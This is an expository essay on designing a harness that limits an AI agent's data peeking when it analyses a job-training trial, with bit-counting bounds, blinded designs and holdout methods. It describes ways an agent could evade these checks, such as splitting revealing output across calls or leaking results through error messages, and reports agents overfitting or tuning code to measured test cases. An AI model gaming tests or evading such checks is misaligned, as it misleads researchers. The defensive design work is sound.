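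Two free calls can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Suppose call 4 shows that the trained arm is better educated by two standard errors, and a pooled regression shows a correlation of 0.4 between education and earnings. The agent now knows that a plain comparison of earnings will probably favour training. If it chooses that comparison over one that adjusts for education, its chance of a false positive is about 10%. Fixing the list of covariates before call 4 prevents this. More crudely, the agent could print every participant's earnings in one call and every participant's arm in another, in the same order.

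### Designing a study without its outcomes

Statisticians worked out the idea for studies in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. Donald Rubin (2008) argues in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* that analysts should remove the final outcomes from such a data set and keep them hidden until the design is complete. Design includes choosing the comparison groups, checking that they are similar and writing the main analysis plan. (This is a different Rubin from the one who ties families of tests to claims.)

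One of his examples compares two operations for breast cancer, using about 5,000 cases from a US cancer registry. The analysts removed the survival data, listed about twenty characteristics that might have influenced the choice of operation, and modeled each woman's probability of getting one operation rather than the other. They sorted the women into five groups by that probability and checked whether, within each group, the women who had one operation were similar to those who had the other in age, marital status and other characteristics. Where they were less alike than randomization would have made them, the analysts added terms to the model and checked again. A broad rule would charge for every round of this, although no round could show which operation saved more lives. The final results broadly agreed with those of six randomized trials.

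In another example, cigarette smokers in an old US data set were younger than cigar and pipe smokers. Comparing the two within nine age groups gives a death rate about 50% higher for cigarette smokers, while comparing them without age groups gives nearly the opposite conclusion. An analyst who could see the death rates while choosing the age groups could choose them to get a particular conclusion.

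*Bridging observational studies and randomized experiments* (2017) turns the principle into four ordered stages and has researchers write the protocol for the statistical analysis before they see any outcome. But *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) reports that people who analyse observational data have traditionally not separated design clearly from analysis. An agent that receives the complete data in one file won't have the two separated either, unless the harness does it.

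Donald Rubin notes that intermediate outcomes, such as whether patients kept to their treatment, are a complication. The six-month outcomes in the worked log are an example. Assume again that earnings at six and twelve months have a correlation of 0.7. If the agent sees a gap of two standard errors in six-month earnings and therefore tests twelve-month earnings, its chance of a false positive is about 22%. Anything measured after the training started should so count as an outcome, even if the final claim won't mention it.

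In a related practice called blind analysis, physicists hide the result until they have settled how to select events and estimate errors. They may, for instance, add a secret constant to the result or close off the part of the data where a new particle would appear. A harness could likewise add a secret amount to every printed estimate of the training effect and withhold the p-values. The agent could still compare standard errors and debug its regressions without learning whether the estimate is far from zero.

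The harness has to add the secret amount to the printed estimates, not to the data. If it added $37 to the earnings of everyone in the trained arm, those with no earnings would show exactly $37, and the agent could subtract it. A single constant also cancels out when the agent compares the estimates for women and men, so the agent would still see a difference between subgroups.

### Blinded and unblinded looks in clinical trials

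Clinical trial results arrive over months or years, so the people running a trial may want to look at them before it ends. They can pool the arms, which keeps the look blinded, or compare them, which makes it unblinded. E9 is the International Council for Harmonisation's guideline on statistics for drug trials, which the US Food and Drug Administration issued as guidance in 1998. It defines an interim analysis as one intended to compare the arms on efficacy or safety before the trial formally ends. This definition is close to the outcome-revealing criterion, but it depends on intention, which an agent's log doesn't record.

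A newer ICH draft, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), covers trials that change in a planned way after an interim analysis. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026), a trade association of clinical research companies asks for the draft to define "interim analysis" clearly.

The draft recommends using blinded data to update an estimate of how much the outcome varies, which determines how many participants a trial needs. The usual test can then be acceptable at the end, for example in a reasonably large two-arm trial meant to show that a treatment is better. If the trial instead changes its size according to the estimated treatment effect and the analysis ignores this, the false positive rate can more than double.

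Renaming the arms doesn't make a look at the data blinded. The draft recommends that sponsors and investigators not see summaries by group, even under labels such as A and B. If call 5 masked the arms, the agent would still see which of the 18 outcomes has the largest gap, and it could choose that outcome for a two-sided test without knowing which arm did better.

The trial protocol *Feasibility and efficacy of a decision aid for emergency department patients* plans an interim look after 50 patients that covers only recruitment, retention and whether staff are following the protocol. The researchers make no adjustment for this look because it involves no efficacy outcomes. The next look, at about 100 patients, compares outcomes. They will stop the trial then if $p\le0.003$, and they lower the threshold for the final test from 0.05 to 0.047 to account for this look.

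Early looks can add very little to the false-positive rate if the threshold for stopping is strict enough. *Study protocol for a randomized, blinded, controlled trial of ketamine* schedules looks at 70, 140 and 210 patients, with thresholds of 0.000015, 0.0015 and 0.0081. *Liberal transfusion strategy to prevent mortality and anaemia-associated, ischaemic events* sets a threshold of 0.001 for its one unblinded look, after about 1,450 patients, and leaves the final threshold unadjusted.

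### Looking with no intention to stop

Whittington (2015), in *Interim analyses and statistical penalties*, asked a forum of medical statisticians whether an interim look at the data should carry a penalty if the trial will continue to its planned end whatever it shows. He couldn't see why it should. Arithmetically he is right, because if the final test, its threshold and the sample are all fixed, looking halfway through leaves the false positive rate at 5%. If the researchers could stop and declare success at the halfway point with $p<0.05$, the rate would be 8.3%.

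It is hard to ensure that seeing interim results doesn't change how a trial is run. FDA's draft warns that people who know these results may recruit different patients or treat them slightly differently, in ways that no later analysis can correct. It therefore recommends that an independent committee see the unblinded results and pass on only its recommendations.

A token charge for each interim look is another safeguard. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe the oldest such scheme, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, which originally required a result of three standard errors at interim looks and 1.96 at the end. A modified version uses a p-value of 0.001 for the interim looks. With one look halfway at 0.001 and the final test still at 0.05, the overall false positive rate is only about 5.02%, even if someone was secretly prepared to stop at the halfway look.

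An agent's promise not to act on call 5 gives no comparable protection, because the agent chooses its next analysis after reading the table. But if the agent registers a complete test before call 5, including the outcome, participants and covariates, and the harness runs that test unchanged, call 5 can't affect that test's false positive rate. Only tests that the agent devises after seeing the table need to be charged for call 5. In the worked log the agent registered nothing, so call 5 is charged in full.

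Trials also allow interim looks at the data that can lead researchers to give up but not to declare success. FDA's draft recommends "nonbinding" futility rules, which let researchers either stop a trial that looks hopeless or continue it. These rules don't raise the false positive rate, because stopping early for futility only removes a chance to declare success. The same exemption applies to an agent that gives up and reports no finding, but not to one that gives up on earnings and tests debt instead, because it has replaced a poor chance of a significant result with a new one.

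Unplanned looks are possible too, at a price that depends on what they showed. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe a method that starts from a planned test. At any moment, the researcher can calculate the probability that this test would reject a true null hypothesis, given the data so far:

$$A=P(\text{planned test rejects}\mid\text{data so far}).$$

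The researcher may then replace the rest of the plan with any other test of the same hypothesis whose false positive rate, given the data so far, is at most $A$. The average of $A$ over the possible results of the first look can't exceed the planned 5%, so the overall false positive rate can't either. The table gives $A$ for a two-sided test planned at 0.05, after a look at half the participants' data.

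| Gap between the arms at the halfway look | Error rate allowed on the other half |
|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 0.6% |
| 1 standard error | 3.8% |
| 2 standard errors | 22% |

Brannath and Fischer prove that this bookkeeping is equivalent to multiplying e-values, as POPPER does. After a gap of two standard errors, the first e-value is $0.22/0.05$, or about 4.4.

The method works only while some data remain unseen. An agent that has explored two of the four sites could use it for the other two. But once an agent has seen the results for all 2,000 participants, those results already determine whether the planned test will reject, so $A$ is either 1 or 0.

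### Recording who has opened the data

Researchers who reuse old data sets have trouble proving that they planned a test before looking at the data. In *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout*, Scott and Kline propose that the archive log each access to a data set, as a library records loans, so that researchers can show they registered their plan before they had the data.

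Kirtley, Lafit and colleagues (2020), in *Establishing a low-threshold data checkout system using REDCap*, built a working data checkout system with standard survey software. A researcher submits an abstract and a list of variables, and a data manager releases a file containing only those variables, along with a receipt showing the date and time. The system can also produce the researcher's full access history for journals that review a study's plan before its results exist.

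A harness can easily act as the data manager. It could release the arm labels and the characteristics recorded before the training first, and the outcomes only after the agent has registered a plan. But a checkout record shows only that someone could have looked at the data. James, a psychologist at the University of York, describes a project in which access fees forced the researchers to take all the data at once, so they limited what they viewed before the analysis. A checkout record would not distinguish them from researchers who had viewed everything. In the worked log, counting missing values requires opening the data file, so a rule that charges for opening the file would charge call 2, even though the agent learns nothing from that call about the effect of training.

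### What reaches the model

An agent's log contains everything the model has seen, whereas a researcher who has a file open may have seen any part of it. If call 6 only saved the box plot to disk, the charge would go to the later call that opened the image, if any did.

Other calls reveal more than their purpose suggests. Code that loads a file often prints the first few rows to check the columns, and each row can pair a participant's arm with 18 outcomes. Five rows out of 2,000 reveal little, since a difference between arms calculated from them has a correlation of only about 0.05 with the difference in the full data. But the same command with a larger row count would print the whole trial. A yes-or-no criterion charges for both calls, and only a rule that measured how much each call revealed could distinguish them.

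Code can also act on results that the model never sees. Suppose a script calculates all 18 gaps, writes the name of the outcome with the largest gap to a file, and prints nothing. The next script reads the name and runs a t-test on that outcome. The output shows one comparison although the code made 18, as with a loop that prints only its smallest p-value, but here the selection happened in an earlier call.

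### A harness that follows the outcomes

A harness could handle these cases by attaching labels to the data, as security software does to trace where passwords or other sensitive values end up. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before the run, the user marks which columns are outcomes and which column is the treatment.
2. Each value that the code calculates inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Average earnings by arm carries both labels, while the pooled average carries only the outcome label.
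3. If the code takes one branch or another depending on a labelled value, whatever it produces in that branch inherits the label too. Otherwise a script could leak a result by printing "done" only when $p<0.05$.
4. Files keep the labels of what the code wrote to them, along with the number of comparisons behind any choice the code made.
5. When output is about to enter the model's context, the harness checks it and charges for it if it carries both labels.

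FDA's draft guideline on trials shows why the labels have to follow derived values. If a trial sets its new sample size from the interim treatment effect, anyone who knows the rule and the new size can work backwards to the effect. The draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each corresponds to a wide range of effects.

Labels tend to spread too far. After the code merges two tables, even the row count may carry both tables' labels, so the harness would need a list of harmless outputs to exempt. Labels also get lost when agents call compiled libraries that don't pass them along.

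A cruder check is to rerun the code instead of tracing values through it. The harness would repeat each call on a copy of the data with the arm labels shuffled among participants, and again with each participant's complete set of outcomes moved to someone else. If the output stays the same under either shuffle, it can't depend on who in which arm had which outcome. Calls 1 to 4 pass because moving the outcomes doesn't change their output, while calls 5 to 12 fail because their output changes under both shuffles.

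A single rerun isn't enough for a call that prints only "significant" or "not significant", since with no real effect the answer is "not significant" 95% of the time. About 100 reruns of each kind would expose such a call roughly 99% of the time. The check also needs fixed random seeds, and it covers only one call at a time. A call that printed both a balance table and a pooled regression of earnings on education would fail, as it should, but if two calls printed them separately, both would pass. To catch this, the harness would have to repeat the whole sequence of calls and compare the combined output.

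### Where the criterion is hard to apply

Missing data can reveal an outcome. Call 2 is harmless because it counts missing values over all participants, but counts by arm can be revealing because training can affect who answers the follow-up survey. If people without jobs are harder to reach, fewer answers in the untrained arm would suggest that training helped people find work. A careful analyst still has to check for unequal dropout, though, and charging for the check would discourage it. One compromise, modeled on the independent committee in a clinical trial, is to have a second model look at the counts by arm and return only an instruction, such as which standard correction for dropout to use.

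Pooled variance is an easier case, although in principle it does contain the treatment effect. With equal arms, it is $\sigma^2+\delta^2/4$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each arm and $\delta$ is the gap between their means. If $\sigma$ is $920 a month and training raises earnings by $90, the gap adds about $1 to the pooled standard deviation. An estimate of that standard deviation from 2,000 people has a standard error of about $15, so the agent couldn't detect the gap. A false positive is possible only when training has no effect, and then there is no gap to detect.

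This reasoning fails for trials meant to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. In these trials, the null hypothesis is that the arms differ, so pooled outcomes are informative even when it is true. That is probably why FDA's draft warns that the usual test can produce too many false positives in such trials, even after a blinded change in sample size.

Analysts use residual plots, which show what a regression leaves unexplained, to check its assumptions. A histogram of the residuals from call 7 reveals almost nothing about the effect of training, because the regression has already removed the estimated effect. But the standard plot of residuals against fitted values can reveal it. In a regression of earnings on treatment alone, the points form two columns, and the horizontal distance between them is the estimated effect. A harness could offer the same diagnostics from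 a regression that leaves out the treatment. These show skewness and outliers nearly as well, and the criterion would not charge for them.

Error messages can also reveal outcomes. A failed conversion might print the entry that caused it, such as "1,250" in the earnings column, which reveals one outcome but not the arm it came from. But an agent can write a line that stops the program unless the trained arm earned more, and the resulting error then reveals that it didn't. This can also happen by accident, because some software for yes-or-no outcomes stops with a warning when a variable predicts the outcome perfectly. If the treatment is the only variable, the warning reveals a very large effect. The harness should therefore label error messages by the data that triggered them, and in doubtful cases replace them with a line number and the type of error.

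No rule that charges for calls can correct for results that were in the model's training data. The proof behind POPPER assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that the agents' training is independent of the data they analyse. A public data set in the training material breaks that assumption. For example, many statistics tutorials include the results of a well-known job-training experiment from the 1970s. An agent that has memorised them can choose the outcome with the largest gap before its first call, and its log will look like that of an agent that planned to test that outcome and was lucky.

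Human researchers have the same problem with famous data sets. The Center for Open Science's *Preregistering secondary data analyses* treats information about prior knowledge of the data as crucial for judging whether an analysis is valid. A model can't reliably report what it remembers, but the harness can test its memory before the first call by asking which outcome has the largest gap. With 18 outcomes, a random guess is right about 6% of the time. A right answer doesn't prove that the model remembers this data set, because it may know from other studies that job training tends to affect employment more than health, and using that knowledge is legitimate. The problem is memory of chance patterns in this particular sample. Asking for exact averages would help detect such memory, and testing the claim on data collected after the model was trained would make it irrelevant.

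## Charging by how much information a call returns

A yes-or-no criterion charges the same for a call that prints five rows of the trial data as for one that prints all 2,000. A finer rule charges for how much information a call could have given the agent, whatever kind of call it was. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. An output with eight possible values carries at most three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight cases. The harness needs only the number of different outputs the call could have returned, so nobody has to decide whether a box plot is a test.

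### From bits to a threshold

The basic bound appears in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. For an agent that explores and then runs one final test, the argument has four steps:

1. Fix everything that doesn't depend on the data, including the model, its instructions and the random numbers it uses to generate text. The agent's choice of final test now depends only on the outputs it has read.
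2. If those outputs contain at most $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ versions of what the agent could have read. Each version leads to one test, so the agent can reach at most $2^b$ tests.
3. For any one of these tests, fixed in advance, a true null hypothesis gives $p\le t$ with probability at most $t$.
4. Adding up these probabilities over all the tests gives an upper limit on the chance of a false positive, $2^b\,t$.

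The agent can safely test at

$$t=\frac{\alpha}{2^b}.$$

Multiplying a p-value by $2^b$ is a Bonferroni correction over the tests the agent could have run, which is the correction that follows from the argument about forking paths. It holds for any data and any agent, including one that is trying to cheat. But it limits only the false positive rate averaged over everything the agent might have read. LORD needs a limit on the rate given what the agent did read, so the corrected p-values aren't suitable for it. A user who wants several tests can divide $\alpha$ among them, then divide each share by that test's own $2^b$, where $b$ includes the bits from earlier verdicts.

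If the agent asks only whether the trained arm earned more on average, the answer is one bit, so the threshold for the next test is 0.025. After ten such answers there are 1,024 possible histories, so the threshold is about 0.00005.

Call 5 of the worked log returns 36 averages. A three-digit number has about a thousand possible values, or roughly 10 bits, so the table contains about 360 bits. The threshold is then $0.05/2^{360}$, or about $2\times10^{-110}$. To pass, a gap between the arms would have to be 22 standard errors wide. The standard error for earnings is $41, so the training would have to add about $900 a month.

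The bound is useless here because nearly all of those $2^{360}$ histories lead to the same few tests. If the agent can only run a t-test on one of the 18 outcomes, it can reach only 18 tests however much it has read, and a threshold of 0.0028 is enough. A harness can therefore count either the possible histories or the available tests, and use the smaller number. To count the tests, it needs a menu fixed before the agent reads anything, and an agent that writes its own code has no such menu.

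### Coarser answers

The harness can also reduce the charge for a call by returning less information. The table shows five ways for call 5 to report on the same 18 outcomes. The last column gives the gap, in standard errors, that the next test would need.

| What call 5 returns | Possible outputs | Threshold for the next test | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any gap exceeds three standard errors | 2 | 0.025 | 2.2 |
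| The outcome with the largest gap | 18 | 0.0028 | 3.0 |
| Up to two outcomes with gaps above two standard errors | 172 | 0.00029 | 3.6 |
| The direction of every gap | 262,144 | 0.00000019 | 5.2 |
| All 36 averages, to three digits | about $2\times10^{108}$ | $2\times10^{-110}$ | 22 |

The second row matches the Bonferroni threshold for 18 tests, as it should, because the agent learns only which test to run. The fourth row requires a far stricter threshold than the second, although it looks vaguer. Eighteen directions can encode over a quarter of a million different instructions to the agent, even if a sensible agent would ignore most of them.

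Coarse answers omit information an analyst needs. If a call returns only the name of the outcome with the largest gap, the agent can't tell whether that gap is 1.5 standard errors, which is unremarkable among 18 outcomes, or six. If the code had counted −99 as someone's earnings, an odd average might have revealed the mistake, but a name or a direction would not. The agent can look for such errors in the pooled outcomes without using any of the budget, provided the budget covers only the relation between arm and outcome. An error that affects only one arm would be harder to find.

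The harness must also fix the format of the answer. If the agent's own code writes the output, then the wording, the number of decimal places and whether any output appears can all carry information.

### Max-information and noisy answers

Counting possible outputs gives no credit for random noise. An average printed to three digits costs 10 bits even if the harness has blurred it until the last two digits mean nothing. Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure that does give credit, called max-information. If $X$ is the data set and $Y$ the output, it is the smallest $k$ for which

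$$P(X=x\mid Y=y)\le 2^k\,P(X=x)$$

for every possible data set $x$ and output $y$. In other words, no output makes any data set more than $2^k$ times as probable as it was before. An approximate version allows exceptions with a total probability of up to $\beta$.

Max-information is suitable as a charge because it adds up across calls, even if the agent chooses each call after reading the last result, and because nothing the agent later does with an output can increase it. The harness can therefore ignore the agent's reasoning. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) turned the measure into a rule for p-values. After calls with approximate max-information $k$, the threshold for the test is $(\alpha-\beta)/2^k$.

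This rule is stricter than counting histories when outputs are exact, so it is worth using only when some answers are noisy. Dwork and colleagues' general formula for an output with $N$ possible values is $k=\log_2(N/\beta)$. For one yes-or-no answer, the best choice of $\beta$ gives a threshold of 0.0003, compared with 0.025 from counting histories.

The usual way to add noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting individuals' records. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. For $n$ independent records, Dwork and colleagues prove that its approximate max-information is at most

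$$\log_2 e\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2n}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\right).$$

In the job-training trial, one person's employment status can change the gap in employment rates by 0.1 percentage points. The table applies the formula to a noisy version of that gap, with $n=2{,}000$ and $\beta=0.01$. The gap's own standard error is about 2.2 points.

| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation of the added noise | Bits | Threshold for the next test |
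|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 8.9 | 0.00009 |
| 0.01 | 14 points | 1.2 | 0.0175 |

With the smaller amount of noise, the answer is informative, but the charge is nearly as high as for an exact three-digit number. The larger amount makes the charge low, but the agent learns almost nothing. It would be better for the harness to report whether the gap is above two standard errors, below minus two, or in between. That answer has three possible values and a threshold of 0.017. Noise is more useful in very large data sets, where it can be much larger than the sampling error and still be small next to any effect worth finding.

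Noise guarantees for averages also don't extend to p-values. The guarantees work because changing one record barely moves an average. With 2,000 yes-or-no values, it moves the average by at most 0.0005. According to *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019), the same change can move a p-value by more than $0.37/\sqrt n$, which is 0.008 here. The harness should therefore add noise to the averages the agent explores and run the final test on the exact data, at the threshold given by Rogers and colleagues' rule.

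### A holdout the agent can consult repeatedly

Dwork and colleagues' best-known algorithm, Thresholdout, is for an analyst who explores one part of the data freely and checks ideas against held-out data. Ordinarily the held-out part stops being fresh once its answers influence the next idea. Thresholdout limits what each check reveals:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to average, such as whether a classifier labels a record correctly.
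2. The algorithm computes the average in both parts of the data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds noise, it returns the average from the exploration data. The analyst learns only that the result held up.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

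Only results that fail to hold up use the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failures grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 exploration records and 10,000 held-out records, with 10,000 attributes and labels set by coin flip. An analyst kept the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in both parts and built a classifier from them. The ordinary holdout put the classifier's accuracy above 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate. When 20 attributes really were related to the labels, Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

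The demonstration used looser settings than the proof requires. The proof's formula requires about a million held-out records to answer 12 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Thresholdout also returns averages, while a significance budget requires verdicts on whether results are significant.

A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, is closer to what an agent needs. It answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out data, including whether a p-value is below some level, and it limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. Fifty unrestricted answers would carry 50 bits. If at most two can be "yes", only 1,276 sequences of answers are possible, which reduces the total to 10.3 bits and gives a threshold of 0.00004. Questions with a predictable answer therefore add few bits, but the analyst has to choose them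 so that "yes" is rare.

### Information and bias

Worst-case charges depend on what an agent could do with an output. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure what an analyst actually does with it. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ be the estimates an analyst might report, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ their true values, and $T$ the number of the one the analyst chooses. If each estimate varies around its true value roughly as a normal variable with standard error $\sigma$ would, then

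$$\bigl|E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\bigr|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)} .$$

The left side is the bias, the average error that selection causes. $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how much the choice depends on their chance variation. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69. If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, the mutual information and the bias are both zero.

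For an agent that always reports the largest of 18 unrelated null gaps, the mutual information is $\ln 18$, or 2.9, and the bound is 2.4 standard errors. The reported gap actually averages about 1.8. If the agent instead picks at random among the top three, the mutual information falls to $\ln(18/3)$ and the bound to 1.9. Russo and Zou simulated a similar random choice and found that it reduced bias but missed more real effects when those effects were moderately strong.

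Some looks at the data add little or no bias, even though a worst-case rule would penalize them heavily. With normally distributed data, an analyst can discard the variables that vary least without biasing the averages of the others, because the sample variance carries no information about the sample average. A plot can show every data point, but Russo and Zou's penalty depends only on the features a person takes from it. If the person notes the number of clusters, and almost any sample would have shown three, the penalty is close to zero. Picking the largest estimate also causes less bias when there is a strong real effect, because the same estimate is largest in nearly every sample.

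The mutual information bound is hard to turn into a budget. Nobody can observe which features a language model takes from a box plot, so the harness would have to estimate the mutual information by running the agent many times on resampled data. The bound also concerns average error, which can be small even when the risk of a false positive is large. According to Dwork and colleagues, one bit of mutual information can leave a 5% chance of a false positive even at a threshold of 0.001. An agent that usually ignores the data but occasionally exploits it fully would pose this kind of risk.

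### Agents that receive only verdicts

Several groups applied these ideas to AI agents in 2026. The agents in their experiments improve software or machine-learning models rather than test scientific hypotheses, but they face the same problem of choosing each step after seeing earlier results from the same data set.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present REUSE, a procedure for agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep the changes that help. In each round, the agent proposes $K$ modifications. REUSE compares each with the current system on a fixed evaluation set and tells the agent only which one, if any, it has promoted to replace the current system. If there have been $p$ promotions before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to place them among the earlier rounds and $K^p$ ways to choose the winners. REUSE divides the error allowance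 over all these histories and over the $K$ comparisons in the current round:

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}} .$$

The remaining factors divide the allowance among rounds and numbers of promotions. Because $1/[t(t+1)]$ sums to 1 over all rounds and $1/[(p+1)(p+2)]$ sums to 1 over all values of $p$, the total error is at most $\alpha$. REUSE uses part of $\delta_{t,p}$ for the test itself and the rest for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With $K=8$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the allowance for one comparison is 0.0016 in round 1 and about $2\times10^{-9}$ in round 10 after two promotions.

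Sun and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improve a classifier of forest types for 200 rounds, and ran this experiment 30 times for each rule. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows four of the eight rules they compared. Each cell gives false promotions out of all promotions, then the final accuracy gain in percentage points.

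| Promotion rule | 2,000 evaluation examples | 10,000 evaluation examples |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the best-scoring candidate | 75 of about 390; 7.04 | 71 of about 426; 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at 0.05 | 4 of about 192; 6.45 | 3 of about 243; 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 comparisons | 0 of about 39; 2.35 | 0 of about 195; 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 96; 7.02 | 0 of about 177; 7.19 |

REUSE prevented false promotions with almost no loss of accuracy. But Bonferroni, which ignores the histories, had no false promotions either, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. The thresholds alone also don't explain why REUSE gained so much more than Bonferroni with 2,000 examples. Bonferroni's threshold was 0.00003 throughout, which is laxer than REUSE's after a promotion when each round has eight candidates. Under REUSE, the agent can use separate development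 data to pick one candidate per round, which lowers the charge and may explain the difference.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much agents lose when feedback is coarse. Agents based on Claude Opus trained models on eight data sets, including images, text and census records. In one condition they saw each model's validation score, and in the other they learned only whether the score beat the best so far, which is one bit of feedback. On fresh data, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight data sets.

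With one-bit feedback, 50 submissions and seven improvements give about 14 million possible histories, or 23.7 bits. On 5,000 validation examples, the bound guarantees that the measured accuracy of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, compared with 2.4 points for the first model.

Bertran and colleagues also had a model compress each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) and gave that summary to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints, so the strategies were evidently simple. But 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry over 500 bits, so even a short message can contain a lot of information.

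### Feedback on many criteria

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies feedback that covers several criteria. With a single score, a leaderboard has to reveal something new only when a submission sets a record. With several criteria, a submission can be the best under one weighting of them and mediocre under another, so the leaderboard has to reveal something new for many more submissions. Tracking the best of $k$ submissions reliably requires a test set that grows only as $\log k$ when the number of criteria is fixed, but as $\sqrt k$ once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of $\log k$. The $\sqrt k$ growth is still necessary if the leaderboard names an approximate winner and gives no scores.

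They then attacked four benchmarks for language models. Their program submitted thousands of random "routers", each of which sends every question to one of two existing models, and combined the routers that seemed to do well into a final one by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it set a record. In the other, it showed a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The final router never came first on held-out questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, it came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of 250 trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task results. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%.

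These were deliberate attacks, with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The comparison still matters for call 5, which reports on 18 outcomes at once, because an agent that can present any of them as its finding has 18 chances to get a favorable result.

### Why benchmarks survive reuse

Worst-case bounds predict more damage than researchers usually find, according to evidence reviewed by Bertran and colleagues. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but models that did better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred prediction contests on Kaggle and found little sign of serious overfitting to the public leaderboards. One explanation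 is that competing models make similar predictions, so thousands of submissions amount to far fewer distinct attempts. Bertran and colleagues' own explanation is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words.

The main reason not to extend this reassurance to small scientific data sets is that the same bias matters much more in a significance test than on a leaderboard. Suppose reuse inflates a result by two standard errors. For a classifier with 75% accuracy on 50,000 examples, that is 0.4 percentage points, which is small compared with a gain of several points. In a trial of a programme that has no effect, the inflation would account for the whole apparent effect and could be enough to make it statistically significant.

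The guarantees also weaken when the validation set is small. The image and text-classification tasks in Bertran and colleagues' study had at least 5,000 validation examples. With 200, their bound for one-bit feedback would widen from 2.4–4.7 points to 12–24 points. REUSE could stop working altogether. If two systems gave different results on 20 of 200 examples and the new one won all 20, the p-value would be about one in a million, still far above REUSE's threshold of $2\times10^{-9}$ in round 10 after two promotions.

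Benchmark studies also mostly concern people and agents that see scores, while an agent analysing a trial has the records themselves. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The gains failed to reproduce from a 128-token summary at all 38 of these checkpoints and at only six of the other 64.

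Overfitting doesn't require such instructions. In Gallego (2026), *Gaming Without an Attacker*, three leading models optimised small programs for graphics processors, with detailed feedback on a few test configurations. Of the 53 programs that became faster on those configurations, 16 showed no comparable gain, or gave wrong answers, on a configuration the search had not measured. Most of the 16 contained code tuned to the measured configurations. One ran eight times as fast as the original on those configurations but 10% slower than the original on the new one. Two cases were not overfitting, because the hardware had no speed left to gain. Gallego also proves that if programs can recognise individual test cases, even one bit of feedback per round is enough to inflate a score.

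### The worked log in bits

In the worked log, calls 1 to 4 use none of the budget if it covers only the relation between arm and outcome. The table counts what the agent read from calls 5 to 10, before it ran the t-test of earnings among women in call 11. The count again assumes six covariates in each regression and 10 bits for each number. P-values add no bits because they can be computed from the estimates and standard errors.

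| Call | Numbers returned | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 averages | 360 |
| 6 | Median, quartiles and whisker ends of two boxes | 100 |
| 7 to 10 | Seven estimates and seven standard errors each | 560 |
| Total | 102 numbers | 1,020 |

The threshold for call 11 is $0.05/2^{1020}$, or about $4\times10^{-309}$, which is too small for standard software to store at full precision. The training would have to raise women's earnings by about $2,200 a month for the result to meet it. Many of the 1,020 bits are redundant. For instance, once the agent knows the pooled averages, the average for one arm gives the average for the other. Removing 180 bits for this overlap leaves 840, and the threshold is still too strict to meet.

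Counting the choices available to the agent gives a usable number of tests. Suppose the harness had allowed it to report any of the 18 outcomes, for everyone, women or men, with or without covariates. That makes 108 possible tests, so the threshold is 0.00046 no matter what the agent reads. A test with 80% power at 0.05 would have 24% power at this threshold, compared with 39% if the budget charged only for the 25 comparisons the agent actually made. Power is lower because the threshold also accounts for tests the agent could have run but didn't.

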